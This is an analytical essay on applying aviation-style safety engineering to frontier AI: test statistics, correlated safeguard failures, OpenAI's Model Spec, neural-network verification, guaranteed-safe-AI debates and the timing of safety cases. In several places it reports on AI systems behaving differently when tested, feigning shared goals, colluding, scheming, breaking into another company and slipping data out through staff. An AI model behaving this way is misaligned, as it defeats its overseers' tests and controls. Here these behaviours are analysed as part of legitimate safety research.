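AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A large company could plausibly test three billion prompts. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warn that when testing becomes easy, doubts about the test itself become the main concern. One such doubt concerns the "oracle", whatever decides if each output is right.

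With three billion answers, the oracle would have to be a program. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would still have 300,000 answers to check. And if it couldn't detect some kind of harm, no number of trials would reveal that harm.

Test prompts must also resemble real use, but nobody knows in advance what people will ask a general-purpose model. Attackers add to the difficulty by searching for the rare prompts that make the model fail. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could pass every test and still cause harm later. Retraining that fixes one fault may introduce another, so testers can't simply carry over their old results.

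Aviation software would also need billions of trials to demonstrate a very low failure probability, so this problem doesn't set AI apart. Littlewood and Strigini complain that aviation's software rules asked for such a probability and then, since nobody could prove it, accepted other, insufficient evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability because their results did not deserve confidence. Aircraft engineers rely instead on written requirements, code that others can review, and a record of how they built and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini find little hard evidence of how well these practices work, but the practices let a reviewer trace a behaviour back to a decision somebody made. Reviewers mostly can't do that with a trained network, which is a better argument that classical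 methods fit AI poorly than the need for billions of trials.

The need for billions of trials also matters less while models fail often. On OpenAI's set of known tricks, Astra failed to refuse about one harmful request in 12, and testers can measure a rate that high with a few hundred prompts. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. A developer could support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, for one kind of user and one kind of task, with 30,000 trials without a failure and a reliable way to judge each result.

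### Safeguards that fail together

Since developers can't make any single safeguard reliable enough, they combine several, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

If the same requests defeat all three safeguards, the system fails once in 100 times and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Even a small overlap makes failure much more likely. If each safeguard still fails only once in 100 times, but one request in 1,000 gets past all three because of a shared weakness, the system fails at least once in 1,000 times, which is a thousand times as often as if the failures were independent.

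Programmers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. In a well-known test described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about seven inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail.

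Testing can show that versions fail together, but it can't rule out joint failures at very low rates. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

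Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked the same question about AI. In this October 2025 preprint from universities in Bochum and Bonn, they took seven techniques for making models behave well and considered whether each would survive seven conditions:

- The technique is too costly for developers to adopt.
- Models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
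- A model learns early to pretend that it shares its makers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models have nearly the same weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers. In the version with AI feedback, another model rates them by written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge the last two vulnerable to the same six conditions, all except cost. They judge human feedback vulnerable to five of these, but not to collusion, since no second AI does the rating. Pretence, for example,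 affects all three techniques because a model that behaves well only during training would get good marks from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor.

Other pairs of techniques share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that these two clearly share only one weakness, which is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. But they knew of no leading model trained through debate, so the best combination in theory may not work in practice.

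Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reached their judgments by argument, not experiment, and their grid of yes-or-no entries can't show how often two techniques would fail together. In the text, they describe iterated amplification, in which people split a task into parts for weaker AIs, as open to deception and collusion, but in the grid they mark it as safe from both. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so they give no estimate for a set of safeguards like the one around Astra.

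Even so, the preprint counts against the view that classical methods can't be applied. Looking for failures that several safeguards share is ordinary safety engineering, and two academics were able to start on it without a complete specification or failure rates. Foom, a science journalism site, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI say they intend to use defence in depth. Dung told the site that little systematic thought had gone into what this means, and was surprised that outsiders were the ones to raise the question.

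### Whether OpenAI's Model Spec is a specification

A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough for someone to check. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the document works. Some rules are absolute, such as those against helping anyone build a bomb. Others are defaults that users or developers can change. For grey areas, the Spec lists considerations to weigh. For instance, a model acting on someone's behalf should favour steps it can undo and keep its actions in proportion to the task, but it should also finish the task quickly and well.

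The absolute rules come closest to a safety requirement. A requirement such as "The controller must not give the open command while the train is moving" is easy to check because instruments can measure both the command and the motion. A tester can also check, with some effort, whether an answer contains usable instructions for a bomb. But two careful testers could disagree about whether an action was proportionate to its task without either being wrong under the Spec.

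On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Relying on values and judgment may well be the best way to guide a capable model, but it makes the Spec harder to use as a checklist.

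In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the examples added to the spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Mowshowitz also finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI does not claim that its models meet the Spec. It explained in March that training can never cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It also released a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. These tests can reveal faults but can't support strong claims. For example, if a model passed 30 randomly chosen tests of one rule, testers could only say with 95% confidence that it breaks the rule less than 10% of the time.

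A bigger gap is that OpenAI does not list a systematic search for hazards among the things that usually lead it to change the Spec. It lists public feedback, problems found inside the company, policy changes, and new abilities or products, which are all sensible reasons. But a model could follow every rule and still cause a harm that nobody had thought to write a rule about. Bloomfield and Rushby traced the software failures behind aircraft accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards. The Spec also covers only the model, not the monitoring and other software around it.

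OpenAI therefore has a partial specification for its general-purpose models, so the claim that such models have none is too strong. The company could trace each absolute rule to the hazard it prevents, then look for hazards that no rule covers. Hazard analysts also don't need a complete specification before they start. In STPA, they write the safety requirements during the analysis.

### Khlaaf's reply: assess each use separately

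Khlaaf agrees that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for everything at once, and argues that AI developers should instead state an operational design domain, as makers of self-driving cars do, and assess the model within it. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles.

Assessors using the method fill in a table that records, for each hazard, the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, any protected group affected and the assets at stake. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is training data that doesn't properly represent some groups of patients. The trigger is the use of a skin-cancer classifier on someone who isn't white, and the possible result is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the hazard's severity as critical and its frequency as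 probable. The assessors then propose a remedy and rate the risk again, repeating these steps until they find the risk acceptable.

For a general-purpose product, this would be a lot of work. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for every intended use and lists 17 sample domains, from conservation to law. The list also includes eight main roles for people and six main parts of a system, so assessors would have 17 × 8 × 6 = 816 combinations to consider. They could dismiss many of these quickly, and software could generate the combinations, as Thomas showed for the train doors. Khlaaf also considers the full safety process too rigorous for uses that are not critical, so a developer would not have to write a safety case for uses such as composing birthday poems.

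Keeping users inside the domain would be harder. A self-driving car can detect that it has left the motorway, but a user can take an office assistant outside its domain just by asking about chest pain. The developer would have to recognise and refuse such requests, or assess the medical use as well. Refusing would remove part of what customers pay for, and the filter would make mistakes. A warning in the terms of use would be easier to add but wouldn't prevent these requests. People who want help with a weapon would leave the domain on purpose, so developers would still need a separate analysis of misuse.

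Khlaaf also calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem, so a rating such as "probable" in Khlaaf's method remains a matter of judgment. But Khlaaf rejects cost as a reason for skipping a measure unless developers support it with figures, as the British rule requires. In 2023, Khlaaf had seen no such figures from them.

Developers can define an operating domain for some uses of a model without limiting what customers can do. OpenAI chooses the tools, network access and human supervision for its training runs and internal coding agents. When it isolated its training environments more strictly after the break-in at Hugging Face, it in effect narrowed their operating domain. The open-ended use of a public chatbot can't explain why a developer would skip a hazard analysis for training runs and internal agents.

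### Dobbe's reply: a missing specification is a finding

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws a harsher conclusion in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. If software is so complex that nobody knows what it should and should not do, nobody can approve it. Engineers call this the "curse of flexibility". Dobbe considers the missing specification a defect in the product, which makes frontier models "unsafe-by-design". He wants developers to use system-safety methods as a baseline, and thinks certifying the models themselves would only give a false impression of safety.

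The lack of a specification is a problem with the model, and it doesn't exempt the developer from safety analysis. No inspector would excuse a railway from hazard analysis because it couldn't say when its train doors should stay shut. The reliability engineer writing for MIRI describes the same rule in mature industries, where companies don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety with enough confidence.

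A model's capabilities clearly affect how much harm it can cause, contrary to Dobbe's claim that the real risks of these models had nothing to do with their capabilities. Astra has since found and used previously unknown security flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. The phrase "unsafe by design" is also too broad if it covers anything with an open-ended use, since it would then cover ordinary personal computers. Dobbe's argument better supports assessing the systems people build with a model than condemning every model.

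Taken literally, his view would prevent a company from offering its main product, a general-purpose chatbot. The company could offer models only as parts of systems that someone had analysed. It would also have to let the builders of those systems see more of how the model works, and so give up some commercial secrecy.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest a milder course for systems that nobody can prove safe enough. Society could accept a less strict requirement, at least early in a system's life, as long as people treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, not a conclusion from the technical evidence. Developers could keep their general-purpose products but would have to state how much risk remains after all their safeguards. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of that risk.

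## Formal verification: what can be proved about software and about a neural network

A model can still fail on the next prompt after three billion trials without a failure. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, and it can cover every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody thought to test. Aircraft engineers use it sparingly, and it is still rarely feasible for neural networks.

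### What a proof has to show

Engineers call the claim they have to prove a proof obligation. For a program or network f, it usually has this form:

for every input x in a set X: if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds

P, the precondition, specifies which inputs the claim covers. Q, the postcondition, specifies what must be true of the output. For a train door controller, x is a set of sensor signals, P(x) means that the train is moving, and Q(x, f(x)) means that the command f(x) is not "open". For a program that recognises road signs, P could mean that x differs from a given photo of a stop sign by at most one brightness step out of 255 in each pixel, and Q would mean that the program still outputs "stop sign".

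A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It may find a proof or a counterexample (an input where P holds and Q doesn't), but it often runs out of time first.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. In many networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The last step is called ReLU. For example, ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2.

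Suppose a tiny network sets the closing force y of a train door from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The force must never exceed 2.5. Testers can't try every pair of readings, because there are infinitely many, but they can work out the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The force is greatest when h₁ is largest and h₂ is smallest, so it can't exceed 2 − 0 = 2. That is below 2.5, so the requirement holds for every pair of readings.

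Now put a second layer between the first one and the output:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

y = g₂ − g₁

| Quantity | Range from interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Force with one layer, h₁ − h₂ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| g₁ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| g₂ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Force with two layers, g₂ − g₁ | −2 to 3 | 0 to 2 |

The deeper network is just as safe, since its force never exceeds 2 either. But the interval method now gives an upper bound of 3, so it can't prove that the network meets the requirement. The force could reach 3 only if h₁ were 2 while h₂ was 1, but h₁ is 2 only when both readings are 1, and then h₂ is 0. The method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated although both depend on the same two readings, and it loses more of this information at each layer.

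The proof succeeds if we split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is no larger than x₂, then h₂ is 0, so g₂ equals h₁ and is at most 2. If x₁ is larger, then h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, so g₂ is again at most 2. Since g₁ is never negative, the force can't exceed 2 in either case.

The best verifiers combine these two ideas by splitting the problem into cases and tracking formulas instead of bare ranges. Each unit that might or might not output zero can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers use bounds to rule out huge groups of cases at once, but they still run out of time on hard problems.

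### How large a network verifiers can handle

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. Its main test was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 learned parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible recommendations. Some of the paper's proofs took days, and some attempts never finished.

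These problems are now easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest, which had 13 verifiers this year. The contest includes 186 questions about ACAS Xu, each with a time limit of just under two minutes. Three verifiers settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled many of them in about two seconds.

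The winner's results on some of the other networks show how far the field has come.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| A photo classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a larger photo classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

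Size isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to verify, since the winner did better on VGG-16 than on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the organisers had removed the easiest questions from the transformer test. But transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The organisers used transformers with just two or three layers to make verification possible at all, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

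Frontier models are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, which is more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Developers mostly keep the sizes of their newest models secret.

Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained to allow proofs. The best of these was right about 85% of the time on a standard set of small photos. For a similar network with slightly lower accuracy, the verifier could prove that 66% of the answers were right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. When researchers trained that type of network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, its accuracy fell to 57% and the proven share to 35%. A person would barely notice a change of 8 steps, so the guarantees are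 weak despite the large loss of accuracy.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about the vision transformers, while the winner reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but it made ten errors on other tests and came tenth overall. The organisers of the transformer test had also removed most of the questions with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to make every verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check.

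*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verification method to GPT-2, a small, old language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model's next word stays the same when the numbers that represent a short prompt change very slightly. At one of the tested sizes of change, the method certified 54% of the prompts. Some certificates were wrong, so the researchers increased their safety margin until random tests and deliberate attacks found no more errors, which lowered the rate to 40%. Because they set that margin by testing, the result is weaker than a proof. It also covers only the next word and only tiny changes in the numbers, not a user rewording the question.

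### A verifier fast enough would still need a Q

Even if verifiers improved a millionfold and could handle a frontier model, somebody would still have to write Q. Q is one line of arithmetic for the train door, but for a chatbot developers would want something like "this answer does not help anyone cause harm", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

One reason is that Q can refer only to the prompt and the answer, while harm depends on who reads the answer, what else they know and what they do next. The same paragraph about growing bacteria could help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. An attacker could also split a forbidden task into 20 harmless-looking questions, and each answer might satisfy any reasonable Q.

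Developers could instead prove a simpler property, such as that the answer contains no DNA sequence from a list of dangerous ones. But a short program that filters the answers could guarantee this for a model of any size, so engineers would do better to verify the filter. Developers could also try to prove that a second network classifies the answer as harmless. The guarantee would then depend on that network's criteria for harmlessness, which nobody has specified either.

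The sentence classifiers in the competition show how hard it is to define even a simple meaning precisely. One of them is supposed to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. Its makers took example questions, added typing errors, changed words and had a language model rephrase them. Another language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, the makers computed the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all its versions. The verifier then had to prove that a small network would classify every point in the box correctly.

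Across this classifier and a similar one for medical questions, the winner found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a point inside a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. A new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs also leave out the language model that turns sentences into numbers, which is by far the larger network.

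### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to solve the problem of Q by modelling the world as well as the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. They would build this guarantee from three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
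- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, for instance by a proof or by a limit on the probability of failure.

Let W(x, f(x)) be the set of all outcomes that the world model allows when the system gives output f(x) in situation x. The proof obligation then becomes:

for every x in X: if P(x) holds, then every outcome in W(x, f(x)) is acceptable

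Q now concerns consequences, so it can cover harm that isn't visible in the output itself. Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for a complete model of the world. The model can also include more outcomes than could really happen, as a precaution. For example, a railway engineer could assume the worst brakes that any train might have, and a controller that is safe with those would be safe with better ones.

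In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests extracting what a network has learned as ordinary code and verifying that code instead of the network. An automated tool did this for a small network that had learned to add. Tegmark's group then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the network's training data. Tegmark admits that this is a toy example, but concludes that proof is practical enough for the law to require it. He wants to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as countries ban medicines without them.

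### The argument over the world model

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land safely or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk.

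Dickson's next example is self-driving cars. Their makers have spent heavily, lives depend on the result, and formal methods help them check parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that if such proofs were close to practical, someone would already have produced one, because they would be worth a great deal of money.

Dickson thinks the worst AI dangers are even harder to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, the verifier would need to simulate the virus in a human body. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. The data needed for such a simulation are also missing. A Google team needed years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, it isn't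 clear what to model, because a chatbot's reply could end up in an email or a political speech, and a true statement can mislead people when taken out of context.

A reply to Dickson's essay calls much of this a straw man. The proponents want answers to narrow questions, such as whether a DNA synthesis machine can ever make certain known pathogens, or whether anyone can log in to a computer without the right credentials. Answering these doesn't require predicting the effect of every possible virus on the body.

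The reply is right about those cases. "This machine never prints a sequence on this list" is a claim about symbols, and engineers could plausibly prove it about the machine's software. But the claim doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list, and many people worry about an AI that can design new ones. The reply also doesn't help with chatbots. A cautious world model works for brakes because engineers know how bad brakes can get. If a world model allows for everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, almost any answer could lead to harm, and no useful chatbot would pass. So the programme looks promising for machines with a narrow job, but much less so for the general-purpose models that frontier developers sell.

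Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proofs about the biological effects of DNA would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because we don't yet know what much of our own DNA does. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. A company that offered only verified tools would also lose out to competitors with generally capable AI.

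### What happened to the British programme

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI has changed direction. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set aside £59 million for a programme called *Safeguarded AI*, with Dalrymple as its first director. Researchers originally planned to build mathematical tools, develop specialised AI that could use them, and show that the whole approach worked in physical settings.

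ARIA dropped the second part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to think the agency would probably fund none of the applicants, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary skills (ARIA, 2025). The agency later cancelled its next call for physical applications as well. It had started with the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and it now considers that hypothesis disproved.

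Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Since May 2026, the programme has focused on the mathematical tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that important software and hardware are secure, including one to contain AI agents and one to protect the code on Android phones. Its website still mentions power grids and clinical trials as possible demonstrations.

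ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the objections of critics like Dickson, and says it believes in the original vision as strongly as ever. Even so, most of the money for new projects now goes to proofs about software, the use of formal methods that both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds accept.

### Proofs about software have become cheap

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for almost anyone to attempt. The best-known example covers seL4, an operating-system core that controls what other programs on a computer may do. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and its proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than four and a half hours of expert work for each line of code.

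Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this, because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A model may well make up a step that doesn't follow, but a small program called a proof checker tests every step and rejects any that are invalid, so the model has to try again. People don't have to trust the model or read 200,000 lines of proof, but they still have to read the specification, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

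The prediction came true within a year. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). AI has also made it easier to build verifiers for neural networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent two months having Claude write one called Vibecheck, which came second in this year's competition with 97% of the winner's score.

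A month after the Fermat proof, Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

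The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software large amounts of random data to make it crash. Small programs pass the data to each library, and Claude's proofs cover 239 of these programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each program will exit normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without crashing, using memory incorrectly or failing one of the checks its programmers built in. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of random testing could have shown this.

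The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use, so other parts may still contain bugs. It doesn't show that the library's results are right, so a library that opens photos could show the wrong photo and still pass. It also assumes that the computer behaves like a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, but most laptops and phones have other processors.

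None of the proofs is about Claude's own behaviour. They would be just as valid if Claude were dishonest, because the proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote them, but they give no reason to think that Claude will tell the truth about its work or refuse to help with a weapon. A frontier developer has therefore used a classical method on a very large scale to make other people's software more secure, but not to decide whether its own model is safe.

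Developers could use the same technique on the ordinary software that isolates their models during training. People can write a usable Q for this software, such as "no program inside the training environment can send data to an address that isn't on the approved list". Engineers could try to prove this without knowing anything about what the model might attempt. The effort required was a good reason not to try when proofs took 20 person-years, and it is a much weaker one now. But the proof would cover only the routes out that somebody had thought to include. If an agent could get its data out by persuading an employee to copy a file, the engineers would need a hazard analysis to find that route.

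## The view that development moves too fast for assurance

A developer could agree that a hazard analysis would produce useful findings and still decline to do one because they would come too late. An airliner stays in service for decades, so its makers can spend years on a safety case and rely on it for much longer. A language model may be its maker's best product for only a few months, so an analysis that takes three months could end just as the company is ready to replace the model.

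### Three months of review, six weeks between models

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an unusually clear figure for how long it takes to review a safety case. Six outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They raised serious concerns, but when they published them in April 2026, the model was no longer the company's newest. Google DeepMind (2025) had called Gemini 3 its most intelligent model more than four months earlier.

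Developers' own documents can be late too. According to Fortune (2025), Google appeared to publish its longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in late June 2025, months after the full version of the model came out.

Anthropic's releases came closer together in 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 9 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published the same day, dates the system card for Opus 5.5, another leading Anthropic model, to six weeks earlier. That gap may be shorter than usual, but Anthropic also released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 after its February report on Opus 4.6, so the average gap was at most about ten weeks.

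METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk reports, provides more examples of how long assurance takes. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 after 29 days. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

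| Work | Time | Number of six-week gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, from report to review | 4 weeks | 0.7 |
| Study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research | 11 weeks | 1.8 |
| Review of Google DeepMind's safety case | 13 weeks | 2.2 |
| Review of Anthropic's August report, from the date of the models to publication | 16 weeks | 2.7 |

The last of these shows why delay matters. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The warning would have been more useful in July, but METR published it only four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

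The claim that development moves too fast for assurance is right about calendar time but much weaker about labour. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks put in 78 working days. Working full-time, they would have needed 13 days each, or less than three weeks. Some steps have to happen in order, because reviewers must understand an argument before they attack it, but even a month-long review would fit between two releases. Reviewing eight models a year on this scale would take 32 person-months, less than three full-time jobs.

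Writing a safety case takes more work than reviewing one, especially if nobody has done the hazard analysis it depends on. If the whole job took ten times as much labour as the review, doing it for eight models a year would occupy 27 people. A frontier developer that can pay for monitoring on the scale of OpenAI's could probably afford to employ them.

### Faster progress makes an analysis age faster

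The time available for assurance may be shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

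The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If METR is right, an analysis that is three months old today is as far behind as a six-month-old one was in 2025. At METR's lower and upper plausible rates, 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, the equivalent age would be about four and nine months.

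Anthropic attributes its policy's lack of detail about future evaluations and protections to "rapid development". It acknowledges that leaving the details open has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. The policy has also changed quickly, going through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. By then, two newer versions of the policy had taken effect.

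More capable models may also need slower analysis, which could take longest when a company has the least time for it. Once AI can do much of a company's research, the policy recommends very high standards of evidence, because the models might have manipulated the data analysts rely on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

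The speed of development is a good reason not to fix a test years in advance, but it doesn't justify not looking for hazards. An analyst can ask what would happen if a monitor failed without knowing how the next model will score.

### Greenblatt's argument against counting on safety cases

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers probably won't have time for the most demanding kind of safety case. He meant a detailed, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and he suggested limiting that risk to about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gave a company less than a 20% chance of making that case if, within four years, it builds AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

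Greenblatt saw two obstacles, security and scheming. The company would have to protect its model against theft by the most capable governments, which he thought no company could do in four years without crippling its own work. Even if every line of evidence about scheming turned out well, he could imagine lowering his estimate of its chance only to about 3%. The company would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of 12, to 0.25%, perhaps with monitoring and restrictions that would hold even if the model were scheming. He thought a tenfold reduction from such measures might well be infeasible without burdening the company more than it could bear.

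Greenblatt also didn't expect companies to wait until they could make the safety case. A pause might have to last many years, and a company that paused alone would stop being a serious competitor. He also thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful rivals.

He preferred work that would help a developer in a hurry. Researchers could find out which safety techniques work best and develop tests that would give the public and governments clear evidence of danger. He warned against building tests that would support a safety case if they went well but change nobody's plans if they went badly.

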